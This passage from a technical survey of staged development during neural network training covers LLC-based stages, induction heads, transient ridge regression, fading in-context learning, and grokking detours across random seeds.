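The theory assumes that w* is a local minimum, which a half-trained network usually isn't. The estimates are stable in practice if the pull is strong enough, but Hoogland and colleagues consider it an open problem why. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues studied the same language model in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024), and they trust the ranking of the estimates more than the values.

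### From plateaus to stages

Hoogland and colleagues found the boundaries by fitting a smooth curve to the estimates and calculating its slope against the logarithm of the training step. They put a boundary wherever the slope was zero, as it is at every peak or trough. On a flat stretch of a rising curve the slope may only come close to zero, so they also accepted points where it reached a minimum within a set tolerance of zero. The boundaries depend on this tolerance, the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing and the time scale. Once a researcher has fixed these, a program can find the boundaries without further human judgement.

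The procedure gave five stages for each model. LM stands for the language model and LR for linear regression.

| Stage | Training steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Predictions came to match token-pair frequencies |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | The model learned common longer sequences |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads began to form |
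| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads formed |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | Nothing found |
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Answers shrank towards zero |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | In-context learning appeared |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Performance on very large inputs got worse |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | Many normalisation weights in earlier layers shrank |
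| LR5 | 320,000–500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | Nothing found |

### From word pairs to induction heads

In LM1 the language model learns which tokens tend to follow which, for example that "ire" tends to follow "des". Hoogland and colleagues compared the model's predictions with the frequencies of token pairs in the training data. The match was closest at the end of LM1 and then got worse, as one would expect once the model used earlier tokens as well as the current one.

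At about the same point, the model began to use the positions of tokens. Deleting the position information did not change the loss before step 900, but raised it afterwards. During LM2 the model also became much better at predicting common sequences of three or four tokens, such as the four pieces of "Python". To rule out a general improvement, Hoogland and colleagues compared the loss on the last token of 1,000 common sequences with the loss at the same position in ordinary text. The loss fell much more on the common sequences.

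In LM3 and LM4 the model forms an induction circuit, which continues a sequence that has occurred earlier in the input. Suppose a text contains the name Dursley, which the model receives as "D", "urs" and "ley". When "D" appears again, the circuit predicts "urs". It needs attention heads in two layers:

1. A previous-token head in the first layer copies information about each token to the next position. The position of "urs" now holds a record that "D" came before it.
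2. An induction head in the second layer, at the new "D", finds the position with that record and copies its token, "urs", into the prediction.

The circuit works even for a name that never occurred in training.

During LM3 and LM4, two first-layer heads attended increasingly to the previous token. During LM4, two second-layer heads attended increasingly to the place where the current token had occurred before. The test sequences were random tokens, so memorised phrases could not have produced this result. Over the same steps, the loss on the 500th token of a text fell relative to the loss on the 50th, so the model was making better use of a long context.

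The circuit had begun to develop before LM3. Near the start of LM2, the weights of the heads that would later form it had begun to align so that second-layer heads could use the output of first-layer heads, but the heads' attention patterns hadn't measurably changed yet.

Hoogland and colleagues could not explain why the LLC falls in LM3, though they suspect that interactions between heads play a part. They also found no significant change in behaviour or structure in LM5, even though the loss fell almost as much as in LM4.

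### From a blind guess to in-context learning

The regression model's predictions are arbitrary at first. They shrink during LR1, and soon after step 1,000 their average square reaches a minimum of 0.1, compared with 4.125 for the true answers. By then the model has learned to predict almost zero whatever the examples are. Like the language model in LM1, it is making the best prediction that ignores the earlier context.

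In LR2 the model learned to use the examples, and most of the fall in loss occurred in this stage. Without noise, four examples would be enough to determine the four hidden numbers, so further examples only help to average out the noise. The model's gain from the first few examples kept growing throughout training, but its gain from the later ones levelled off at about step 23,000, in the middle of the stage. When it first began to improve on the early examples, it temporarily got worse on the later ones.

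In LR3 and LR4 the model specialises in the training distribution. It continues to improve on typical inputs but gets worse on inputs whose variance is more than about three times the usual value. Over the same period, many weights in its layer normalisation go to zero. Layer normalisation rescales the signals inside a network and multiplies each by a weight. Once most of these weights just before the output reach zero, the output depends on only a few signals, and many other weights no longer affect it. Hoogland and colleagues think this may explain part of the fall in the LLC. LR4 differs from LR3 mainly because layer normalisation weights in earlier layers also go to zero.

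These changes fit the stage boundaries only roughly. In the layer just before the output, the collapse starts towards the end of LR2, and in some earlier layers it starts about halfway through LR2. Hoogland and colleagues found no change that matches LR5. The LLC rises by only 3.56 in that stage, which is less than the average standard deviation of 4.2 across repeated estimates with different random noise.

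The falls in the LLC also have no counterpart in the deep linear networks, which only add patterns as they learn. Hoogland and colleagues note that no existing theory of network development explains the falls.

### What the other seeds showed

In all five regression runs, the LLC curve divided into LR1 to LR5, with very little variation. In all five language runs, it divided into LM1 to LM4, but in three of them LM5 split into two stages. These extra stages would contradict the strict claim of an invariant sequence, but the LLC estimates are noisy late in training, and Hoogland and colleagues drew no conclusion from signs of a similar split in their main run.

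Each seed changed both the starting weights and the order of the batches. The stages that all the runs shared therefore appeared despite both changes, but we can't tell which change caused LM5 to split in some runs and not in others. It is less certain that the starting weights varied in the regression runs, because a passage on the training details describes models that all start from the same weights. That passage may refer to other models in the study, which had a limited number of tasks. If it does apply to the five regression runs, only the data differed between them.

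Five runs are also too few to rule out occasional exceptions. A more serious limitation is that Hoogland and colleagues show only the loss and LLC curves for the additional seeds. The tests they used to interpret the stages, such as the comparison with token-pair frequencies, come from one main run of each model, and they describe their interpretations as specific to those runs. Brainerd's warning about sorting learners into stages applies here, since the part of a run before the first plateau is labeled LM1 whatever the model learns in it. The seeds are shown to match only in the shape of their curves. In the language model, the LLC curve rises twice, dips and rises again. The curves alone can't rule out that the five runs learned different things, though it would be odd for them to share this shape if they did.

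Wang and colleagues trained three more copies of the language model and found both previous-token heads and induction heads in every one. Counting the original, two of the four runs had two heads of each type, and the other two had one of each. But LM3 was missing in some runs, because the LLC of the whole model never went through a falling stage.

This result is hard to reconcile with the finding of LM1 to LM4 in all five seeds. The discrepancy may be because Wang and colleagues estimated the LLC with different settings, including a pull towards the checkpoint twice as strong as in the original analysis. The LLC also fell by only 1.57 in the original run, after rises of 26.4 and 22.5, so a small difference in the method or the seed might erase the dip. Some runs had no dip, but all of them formed previous-token heads, so whether any run skipped LM3 depends on which of the two defines the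 stage.

Training runs can also reach a similar structure by different routes. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) maps tokens in four models trained in the same setting, according to how strongly the tokens affect different parts of the model. Tokens with similar effects lie close together. The maps had much the same overall shape in all four models, including a "fin" of spacing tokens, but tokens broke away from the main body as the fin developed in only two of them.

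Hoogland and colleagues have become more cautious about universality. In the first version of their study, *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (2024), they presented the constant order in the regression runs as a strong form of universality, though they had trained the language model from only one seed. In the latest version, they describe the results as two case studies and do not claim that the developments are universal, even though they now train each model from five seeds. They write that transformers with other architectures, data or training settings may develop differently.

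### One layer instead of two

Hoogland and colleagues also trained a language model with one attention layer instead of two. At step 900, exactly as in the two-layer model, its predictions matched the token-pair frequencies most closely, and it began to use positions and improve on common sequences. But its LLC had already peaked at about step 400 and then fallen until step 900. By the plateau rule, the one-layer model has an extra stage, even though its behaviour during that period developed much as the two-layer model's did. Hoogland and colleagues did not investigate the cause.

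The one-layer model should never reach LM4. At the second "D" in the Dursley example, a head can find the first "D", but the token it needs, "urs", is one position later. The head can't find "urs" by what precedes it, because no earlier layer has copied that information to its position. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) proves that a one-layer transformer can solve this task only if it is exponentially larger than a two-layer transformer needs to be. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) shows that two layers are enough even if the circuit has to match several preceding tokens instead of one.

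This is a weaker exception than a skipped stage. The one-layer model stops early in the same sequence and doesn't reach a later stage without passing through LM4, so it doesn't contradict the order. The two-layer model behaves like a one-layer model for a period and, according to Wang and colleagues, begins to diverge around LM3.

### Which steps had to come in this order

Some of these orders could hardly have been different. An induction head of this type uses the output of a previous-token head, so it can't work before the previous-token head does. The two heads could still have formed together, and Berndt made the same point about skills in children. The evidence that previous-token heads started to form noticeably earlier is therefore a real finding, though it comes only from the main run.

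The order of LR2 and LR3 also follows partly from how the stages are measured. Hoogland and colleagues identify specialisation by a loss of performance on very large inputs, and a model can't lose an ability it hasn't yet acquired. The collapse of the normalisation weights doesn't depend on in-context learning in this way, but it can only happen in a network with layer normalisation.

LR1 comes first because of how the network starts. If all its initial answers were exactly zero, the network would start where LR1 ends, and the stage would disappear. With ordinary starting weights, the stage seems robust. Hoogland and colleagues found that models trained on between 16 and about a million distinct tasks also came close to the context-free guess early on.

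The definitions don't require a language model to learn word pairs before it forms induction heads, and the earlier methods don't have to become part of the later one. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), small transformers learned an artificial task, and their loss dropped suddenly as their induction circuits formed. Earlier in training, the first-layer heads had also reduced the loss through their direct effect on the output. By the end of training, removing that direct effect while keeping the induction circuit intact lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, to 99.98%.

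The data could therefore explain why the models learn word pairs before they form induction heads. If the training text were random tokens with some passages repeated, token pairs would be almost useless for prediction, and copying would be the main skill to learn. Vocabulary size may also matter. Hoogland and colleagues think their small vocabulary made the plateau after LM1 more prominent, because each pair would be much rarer with the usual 50,000 tokens.

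## In-context regression when the number of tasks changes

In the regression experiment of the previous section, every training sequence came with a new task. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, instead trained similar transformers on a fixed list of tasks. The list's length, called the task diversity M, ranged from 1 to 32,768 across runs, and one more run had unlimited tasks. Although all the runs had the same architecture and starting weights, some of the networks went through a stage that others skipped.

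### Two ways to solve the problem

The set-up is the same as before, except that each task t has eight hidden numbers instead of four, and each sequence has 16 pairs of inputs x_k and answers y_k instead of eight. The noise in the answers again has variance σ² = 0.125. The transformer has two layers, four heads per layer and 2.65 million weights. Each run lasted 150,000 steps and used about 154 million sequences.

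One good method is ridge regression, as in the previous section. Its formula doesn't involve the training tasks, so it works just as well on a task the network has never seen.

The other method considers only the M tasks on the list, t₁ to t_M. It gives each one a weight according to how well it fits the examples so far, and takes the weighted average as its estimate t̂ of the task:

w_m = exp(−Σ(y_j − t_m·x_j)² / 2σ²) and t̂ = Σ w_m t_m / Σ w_m.

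This is the discrete minimum mean squared error predictor, or dMMSE. To use it, a network has to store the training tasks in its weights in some form.

In an invented case with one hidden number instead of eight, the list contains two tasks, 2 and −1, and the first example has input 1 and answer 1.6. Ridge regression adds σ² (0.125) to the squared input and estimates the task as 1.6/(1 + 0.125), or 1.42. dMMSE gives the task −1 practically no weight, so it estimates 2.00. That estimate is right if the sequence came from the list, but if it came from a new task of 1.5, ridge regression is much closer.

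On a finite list of tasks, dMMSE has the lowest possible expected loss. Its advantage over ridge regression is greatest early in a sequence, because ridge regression needs about eight examples to estimate eight unknown numbers, while dMMSE can often identify a task from a short list after one or two. The advantage shrinks as the list grows, because a very long list has a task close to almost any possible one, and with unlimited tasks the two methods are the same. When M is 1, dMMSE gives the same estimate whatever the examples are.

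Raventós and colleagues found in 2023 that transformers trained on enough tasks end near ridge regression, even though dMMSE is the best solution for any finite list of tasks. Panwar and colleagues then noticed that with a moderate number of tasks, the loss on new tasks falls and later rises, as it would if the network first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it. Carroll and colleagues call this transient ridge.

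### From one task to 32,768

The table shows how Carroll and colleagues' training runs developed. The last column gives the training step at which the network did best on new tasks, which is when it should be closest to ridge regression.

| Tasks on the list (M) | Path | Step of lowest loss on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Straight to dMMSE | 0 to 40 |
| 6 and 8 | To dMMSE, with a slight bend towards ridge | 1,360 and 1,860 |
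| 16 to 128 | Close to ridge, then to dMMSE | 2,570 to 14,700 |
| 182 and 256 | Towards ridge, then part of the way to dMMSE | 24,900 and 29,700 |
| 362 to 32,768, and unlimited | To ridge, where it stays | 28,300 to 150,000 |

The networks with 182 and 256 tasks might have reached dMMSE with longer training. Their loss was still falling very slowly when training stopped, whereas the other runs had converged.

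The program saved a checkpoint at least every 100 steps, and more often near the start, so the networks with the fewest tasks did not just pass through the ridge stage too quickly to be detected. With 6 or 8 tasks, the improvement on new tasks was brief and only partial. The ridge stage therefore gradually becomes more pronounced as the number of tasks increases, and counting the runs that have it requires choosing a cutoff.

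### Following the runs on one map

Loss on new tasks shows that a network has changed, but not what it now predicts on the training tasks. To find out, Carroll and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the few directions in which a large set of measurements varies most.

They designed the lists so that each longer one contains all the shorter ones. The first task is on every list, so all the networks can be compared on it. At each of 2,203 checkpoints per run, they recorded the network's 16 predictions on 512 sequences from this task. Each checkpoint is therefore a point in a space of 8,192 dimensions, and each run is a path through that space. They then analysed all the paths together and plotted them along the two directions of greatest variation.

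The first direction mostly reflects how far a network has progressed in training. The second separates dMMSE from ridge regression, although neither solution was in the data analysed. When Carroll and colleagues added the two solutions to the map afterwards, the paths with few tasks ran directly to dMMSE. As M increased, the paths bent further towards ridge before turning back, and beyond the threshold they ended at ridge. The predictions for the third to fifth inputs contributed most to the second direction, which is consistent with the two methods differing most when there are few examples.

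Maps of this kind can be misleading. The two directions account for only 27.5% of the variation, and even a random walk produces smooth curves with turning points under this analysis. Evenly spaced checkpoints also gave a noticeably different map from checkpoints concentrated early in training. Carroll and colleagues trust the turning points only because they coincide with the lowest loss on new tasks, which they measured separately.

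They repeated the experiment with three smaller architectures, one with a single head per layer. All four architectures had two layers. The pattern was much the same in all of them, though larger networks stopped leaving ridge at a slightly higher number of tasks. They did not repeat the runs with other seeds, so their study can't show how much the range of task numbers with transient ridge varies between seeds or between random lists of tasks.

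Other groups have found the same pattern with different networks. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, observed it in regression, classification and a game of guessing the next ball from an urn, while varying network width and sequence length. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, observed it in twelve-layer transformers.

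### A trade-off that shifts during training

Why would a network adopt ridge regression at all if dMMSE has a lower loss? Carroll and colleagues suggest that ridge is simpler, and that simplicity matters more early in training than late. They take this idea from a theory of Bayesian inference, in which a learner spreads its belief over all possible settings of the weights and updates it with each new sample. After n samples, the learner's belief in the region around a solution depends mainly on

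n·L + λ·log n,

where L is the solution's loss and λ is its local learning coefficient (LLC), the measure of complexity from the previous section. The learner prefers the solution for which this sum is smaller. The loss term grows in proportion to n and the complexity term only with its logarithm, so complexity can decide the matter at first but loss wins in the end.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that ridge's loss is 0.01 higher per sample than dMMSE's, but its LLC is 20 lower. The learner favors ridge as long as 0.01n is less than 20·log n. At n = 20,000 the two sides are 200 and 198, so the learner switches to dMMSE near there. If the loss gap is only 0.001, the switch happens near n = 250,000. Increasing the LLC gap to 40 as well moves it to about n = 530,000.

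The list of tasks affects both gaps. A longer list reduces the advantage of dMMSE in loss, and it should also make dMMSE more complex, since 128 tasks of eight numbers each are 1,024 numbers to store. Ridge regression is the same procedure whatever the list. This gives three cases:

- With very few tasks, dMMSE is both simpler and more accurate, so the learner never prefers ridge.
- With a moderate number, dMMSE is more accurate but more complex, so the learner prefers ridge first and dMMSE later.
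- With very many, dMMSE is only slightly more accurate and much more complex, so the learner prefers ridge for a very long time.

Carroll and colleagues checked these assumptions as far as they could. The difference in loss between the two formulas shrank as M grew. Among networks that ended at dMMSE, the estimated LLC rose with M and overtook that of the ridge networks at about the number of tasks where transient ridge began. However, the estimate stopped rising above 32 tasks, perhaps because the networks only approximated dMMSE. No network with a very long list of tasks ended at dMMSE, so they could not measure its LLC in that case.

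Measurements of the LLC during training give the explanation mixed support. In some runs with task counts in the lower part of the transient range, the LLC jumped at about the time the network left ridge, as the explanation predicts. With more tasks, the jump was weaker or missing. By then the networks were also going through the late fall in LLC that Hoogland and colleagues found with unlimited tasks, which may have hidden the jump.

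The formula leaves out smaller terms, which can matter when the main ones balance. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) points out that if two solutions have equal loss, the theory also allows a move to the one with lower LLC, in exchange for an increase in the smaller terms. The trade-off between loss and LLC alone doesn't cover such moves.

### Why some networks never leave ridge

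The explanation fits the last row of the table least well. dMMSE has a lower loss than ridge on any finite list of tasks, so a Bayesian learner would eventually switch to it, however long the list. The transformers with 362 or more tasks showed no sign of switching. But the theory describes a learner that compares all possible weights at once, while gradient descent moves one set of weights in small steps. Carroll and colleagues treat the theory as a guide to what a proper account of training might look like, and they leave the question open.

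They consider several possible reasons. The network may be too small to store so many tasks accurately enough to beat ridge, which would fit the slightly lower threshold in smaller architectures. It may need more training, though the networks near the threshold did best on new tasks long before training ended. Or the late collapse of many internal weights may leave a network less able to change. Finally, training may not follow the Bayesian pattern at all.

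Wurgaft and colleagues offer some support for the need for more training. They also describe training as a trade-off between loss and complexity, but they measure complexity by how far a computer can compress the code and data for each method. They take the odds of dMMSE over ridge after N training steps to depend on

γ·N^(1−α)·ΔL − ΔC,

where ΔL is the advantage of dMMSE in loss, ΔC is the penalty for its extra complexity, and γ and α are constants fitted to the networks' behaviour. The switch comes when this is zero, at N = (ΔC/γΔL)^(1/(1−α)). If α were 0.5, for instance, a list that halved the loss advantage and doubled the penalty would delay the switch sixteenfold.

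With three fitted constants, one of them inside ΔC, this model very closely predicted the outputs of transformers across many checkpoints and numbers of tasks. In the urn game, the time of the switch did rise faster than the number of tasks, although the last two measured points departed from the predicted curve. Even with many tasks, the networks were still drifting slowly towards the memorising solution. If the same is true of regression, some of the networks that seem to stay at ridge are moving towards dMMSE too slowly to see. When the two methods give nearly identical answers, the predicted delay approaches infinity, so the ridge stage is effectively permanent.

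Wurgaft and colleagues also found that wider networks switched sooner, so a network's width affects how long the stage lasts even when the tasks are the same.

### Ridge as an unfinished dMMSE

Turnbull and Simon explain transient ridge without relying on competition between two solutions. They studied kernel machines, which predict from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs and, unlike ordinary networks, can't develop new internal features. This means they can't form anything like an induction circuit, but they still learned to do regression in context. A related kind of network with fixed features first generalised to new tasks and then lost that ability.

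Their calculation splits dMMSE into parts of increasing mathematical degree, and a kernel machine learns the low-degree parts from fewer samples. The first part is the average of the training tasks. The next important part multiplies each earlier answer by its input, adds up the results and applies the sum to the new input. With many examples, this sum is roughly proportional to the hidden task, whatever that task is, so a machine that has learned this part behaves approximately like ridge regression. The later parts depend on finer details of the training tasks and pull the estimate towards them. On this account, the network behaves like ridge regression when it has learned only the early parts of dMMSE. As in the deep linear networks, the order arises because some parts of the solution are easier to learn than others.

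The simplest parts of dMMSE reflect only the average and the spread of the tasks. If the tasks followed a normal distribution exactly, there would be nothing further to learn. A random list of tasks never matches that distribution exactly, and the mismatch allows a transformer to memorise the list. A transformer should therefore stay at ridge for longer when the list matches more closely, even if the list contains no more tasks.

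Turnbull and Simon tested this on transformers with 256 tasks in every run. The task lists all had the same average and spread but differed in their fourth-order statistics, which describe features such as how often extreme values occur. With an ordinary random list, the network approached ridge and then began to memorise. When Turnbull and Simon reduced the deviation of these statistics from the normal distribution to 30% of its usual size, memorising began later. When they removed the deviation, the network continued to generalise throughout training. The number of tasks can't explain the delay because it never changed. The best possible loss differed slightly between the lists, but not by enough to account for it, so a theory based on loss and complexity would have to attribute the delay to complexity.

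In a more extreme test, a network with fixed features trained on only four tasks, each with three hidden numbers, chosen to balance one another exactly. The network learned to solve new tasks almost perfectly and had not memorised the four after a billion samples. So the rule that a short list of tasks leads straight to dMMSE holds for random lists, but not for every list.

The calculation applies only to kernel machines on this one kind of task. In transformers, changing the right statistic had the predicted effect, which is good evidence about what causes memorising but doesn't show that the network goes through the same steps internally.

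### In-context learning that fades in classification

A similar stage had already appeared in a different task. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to label images of handwritten characters. Each sequence showed eight images with their labels and then a ninth image to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so the network could find a match and copy its label. Each character also had the same label throughout training, so the network could memorise the labels instead.

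The researchers tested which method a network was using by giving it sequences with randomly assigned labels of 0 and 1, so that memorised labels would not help. Accuracy rose well above chance, then declined over millions of further steps, while the training loss continued to fall. Earlier researchers had trained the same kind of network for only 500,000 steps, stopping before the peak, and in-context learning had seemed permanent. What looks like the final stage of a run may therefore give way to another if training continues.

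The two seeds in each experiment showed no clear difference, and the number of layers had no consistent effect. In-context learning faded more slowly when there were more characters to learn or when the network was wider. When some characters were moderately more common than others, in-context learning came later and faded slowly, but with an extreme imbalance in-context learning never appeared and the network went directly to memorising labels.

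In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) examined smaller networks, with two attention layers, to see what replaces in-context learning. The new strategy was only partly memorisation, because the networks knew which label belonged to each character but could produce it only if it appeared somewhere in the sequence. Heads in the second layer found the correct label and copied it, much as they had during the in-context stage. The change was in the first layer, where heads switched from attending to the previous token to attending to their own position.

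Because the two methods share the second layer, each can help the other develop. Networks trained on data that only in-context learning could solve made very slow progress, but when the researchers gave such a network the second layer of one that had finished ordinary training, it learned quickly. In-context learning isn't a necessary step, though, because networks trained on data that ruled it out still acquired the final method. When these networks were switched to the ordinary data early enough, they went through an in-context stage, but once they had fully acquired the final method, switching them no longer produced one.

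This suggested a way to make in-context learning last. The matching image in the sequence usually differs a little from the one to be labelled, because people write the same character differently. These differences make matching less reliable than memory. When Singh and colleagues made the two images identical, in-context learning appeared and stayed. It also showed no sign of fading in a twelve-layer network, though fading is much slower there anyway.

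Other studies also attribute the outcome to the data. *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (2025) reports that networks rely more on in-context learning when their training environment changes often and the examples are reliable, and less in more stable environments. *Contrast Matters* (2026), which studies fine-tuning with text, finds that models may copy labels indiscriminately from the examples in a sequence unless those examples contrast with one another.

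### Whether ridge is a necessary stage

Piaget's criterion requires that the environment never alter the sequence of stages. The regression runs differed only in their environment, the number of tasks, and this determined whether a network passed through ridge to dMMSE, reached dMMSE without ridge, or stayed at ridge. A network that stayed at ridge may have just stopped early in the usual sequence, but the networks with few tasks violated the sequence because they reached dMMSE without first passing through ridge.

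A network trained on a single task (M = 1) has no reason to read the examples, so it faces a different problem from networks trained on more tasks, and this may be why it skipped the ridge stage. But the network trained on four tasks also skipped that stage, even though it needs the examples to tell which task it has. With 16 tasks the network faces the same kind of problem as with four, and the ridge stage is clearly present.

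These runs still share a partial order, with ridge coming before dMMSE wherever both solutions appeared. This isn't a measurement sequence, because networks trained on few tasks reached dMMSE without ridge. The classification experiments suggest that even this order depends on how the network learns. When Singh and colleagues penalised large weights in their 2023 study, in-context learning persisted for as long as they trained, and the slight ability to use memorised labels appeared and then faded instead. In grokking, which occurs on other tasks, networks memorise first and generalise later.

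## Modular addition, sparse parity and images: runs that take different routes

Grokking is a long delay between memorising and generalising. Early in training, the network gets nearly all its training examples right but does badly on test examples, which it has not trained on. If training continues after the training loss is close to zero, test accuracy rises, often abruptly, to nearly 100%.

Researchers usually study grokking on modular addition, which works like a clock. With a modulus of 113, sums start again from 0 after 112, so 100 + 50 gives 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers, and a network might train on 30% of them. It can memorise those pairs or learn a rule that covers all 12,769. The networks in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) learned a rule based on Fourier analysis. In effect, the rule places the numbers on circles and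 adds their angles, so the sums wrap round automatically.

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a network changes even after its training answers are right because of weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. On this account, a memorising mechanism forms quickly but needs large weights, while a generalising mechanism forms slowly but gives equally confident answers with smaller weights. Weight decay therefore gradually favours the generalising mechanism.

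They tested this in a simulation in which each mechanism's strength was the product of two numbers, as in the deep linear networks, so a small starting value meant a slow start. Grokking appeared when the generalising mechanism learned more slowly but was more efficient. When the two mechanisms learned equally fast, the test loss fell with the training loss. When the generalising mechanism was less efficient, the test loss stayed high. If this account is right, memorising comes first only because it is faster, and it does not prepare the network for generalising.

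### How to draw a training map

Runs with different seeds can grok thousands of steps apart. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, investigated whether such runs also take different routes. They divided training into states using only the weights, without looking at what the network could do:

1. At each checkpoint, they computed 14 statistics of the weights. One is the weight norm, the square root of the sum of all the squared weights. Others describe the average and spread of the weights, or how strongly each layer can stretch its input.
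2. They rescaled each statistic within each run to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
3. They fitted a hidden Markov model to the runs from all the seeds together. This model assumes that a run is always in one of K hidden states. Each state has its own typical values of the 14 statistics, and its own probabilities of moving to each of the other states.
4. They chose K with the Bayesian information criterion, k·ln n − 2·ln P, where k is the number of quantities the model has to estimate, n is the number of observations and P is the probability the model gives to the data. The lowest score wins, so an extra state has to improve the fit enough to pay for its extra quantities.
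5. They assigned each checkpoint to a state and drew the training map, a diagram of the states with an arrow for every move that at least one run made.

The numbers of the states are only labels and do not indicate an order.

### Forty seeds per task

Hu and colleagues trained 40 networks on each task. For addition modulo 113 they used a one-layer transformer, and their hidden Markov model of the training runs had six states. Every run started in state 1 and reached a low loss in state 3, but the runs took several routes between the two. Of the three routes they feature, 1 → 3 was the fastest, 1 → 2 → 3 was slower, and 1 → 5 → 2 → 3 was the slowest.

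The weight norm helps to distinguish these routes. Compared with state 1, it is 0.59 standard deviations lower in state 2, 1.68 lower in state 3 and 2.08 lower in state 5. On the fastest route, the norm therefore drops straight to about its final level. On the slowest, it drops below that level, rises and then falls again. Only a few runs were much faster than the rest, so a study with five seeds could easily have missed them.

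Sparse parity gave a similar result. The network receives 40 bits and must classify whether an odd number of three particular bits are 1, without being told which three. Fast runs went directly from state 2 to state 5, while slow runs went through state 0, where the weight norm was higher.

By contrast, when Hu and colleagues trained networks on each of two image tasks, all 40 runs followed a single path. For the first task, they trained ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network, to sort the photographs of the CIFAR-100 dataset into 100 classes. For the second, they trained a small network on the handwritten digits of MNIST.

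They call a state a detour if some runs skip it and still converge, and if runs that spend more time in it tend to converge later. They counted a run as converged when its accuracy on held-out examples passed a threshold (90% for modular addition). States 2 and 5 are detours in modular addition, and state 0 is one in sparse parity.

Hu and colleagues identified detours by predicting each run's convergence time from the share of its checkpoints in each state. In modular addition, these shares explained 98% of the variation in convergence time. Part of this fit may be arithmetic, because if all the runs are equally long, the share of a run spent in the states before convergence is its convergence time in different units. State 1, which no run can avoid, has a coefficient of 0.98, similar to the two detours' coefficients of 0.95 and 1.19. The regression can't show that entering a detour slows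 a network down, because whatever makes a run slow might also cause it to enter the detour.

### Making routes fork or merge

Hu and colleagues tested whether the task determines if runs take different routes, as the contrast between arithmetic and images might suggest. They kept the tasks the same and changed the networks.

They removed two standard parts of ResNet18 that make training steadier: batch normalisation, which rescales the signals in each layer using their average and spread over a batch, and residual connections, which let signals bypass layers. Without these parts, runs split into a fast and a slow branch right after the initial state. Of the 40 runs, 29 took the fast branch and converged in 3,530 steps on average. The slow branch appeared in 12 runs, which took 7,260 steps on average and varied much more. The counts add up to 41 because a run could enter the slow branch, return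 to the initial state and then take the fast branch.

For modular addition they did the opposite, adding layer normalisation, which the original set-up lacked, and cutting the batch size from 2,048 to 256. The transformer then converged about 30 times faster, the gap between memorising and generalising became much shorter, and all the runs followed the same path. Because they made both changes at once, the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

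| Set-up | States | Map | Average difference between two runs | Variation in convergence time explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 6 | Forks | 0.496 | 98% |
| Modular addition, stabilised | 3 | Single path | 0.038 | 51% |
| Sparse parity | 6 | Forks | 0.183 | 96% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5 | Single path | 0.028 | 9% |
| CIFAR-100, destabilised | 5 | Forks | 0.806 | 91% |
| MNIST | 6 | Single path | 0.063 | 5% |

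The fourth column shows how differently two runs divide their time between the states, averaged over all pairs of runs. The difference is largest for the destabilised image networks, so route variation is not limited to arithmetic. The same task can produce a single path in one set-up and several in another, so an order that holds in 40 out of 40 runs may still depend on a normalisation layer.

### States of the weights and stages of ability

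Networks can follow different forks of a training map and still acquire abilities in the same order. In the original modular addition runs, state 1 contains both the untrained network and the network that has memorised its training examples, so the map doesn't show the largest early change in behaviour. The forks come between memorising and generalising, and every run memorised before it generalised. Hu and colleagues also found a fork among five BERT language models whose training losses fell at about the same rate.

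A single path through the states can be equally misleading. In the CIFAR-100 runs, the weight norm rose steadily from each state to the next. If the states are essentially successive ranges of a quantity that only rises, every run must pass through them in order, much as in one of Brainerd's measurement sequences. A hidden Markov model will also divide a smooth curve into states even if training has no real stages.

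The number of states also depends on the choice of statistics. With the weight norm alone, the same criterion gave 15 states for modular addition instead of 6.

The weight norm was one of the most important statistics in these maps, and researchers disagree about its role in grokking. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) examined 20 runs with different settings. In all 14 that had a substantial gap between memorising and generalising, the norm was lower at the end of the gap than at the start. The starting norm did not predict when a network would generalise, but networks whose norm fell faster tended to generalise earlier. In *When Data Falls Short* (2025), however, networks trained without weight decay generalised on modular arithmetic while their norm kept rising. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) lists further examples and concludes that a falling norm is neither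 necessary for grokking nor a universal sign of it.

An experiment that directly controls the weight norm reconciles some of these findings. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) first let networks without normalisation layers train freely on modular addition. For a given modulus and strength of weight decay, the networks generalised at almost the same norm, within 1–2% as the amount of training data varied. They then rescaled the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple ρ of that value. The networks generalised at every level tested, after a time roughly proportional to e^(7.5ρ), so raising ρ by 0.1 about doubled the time. Rescaling the weights only once had little effect, because the norm soon drifted back.

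In these networks, the norm controls how fast a network generalises, but it does not have to reach a particular value before the network can generalise. This fits the idea of a detour, where a network reaches the same ability later. A low-norm state is therefore not a stage of ability, since a network can acquire the ability without entering it. Truong and colleagues found that layer normalisation changes the norm's effect, because the overall size of the weights then no longer determines the size of the outputs.

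### Shortening or avoiding the memorising stage

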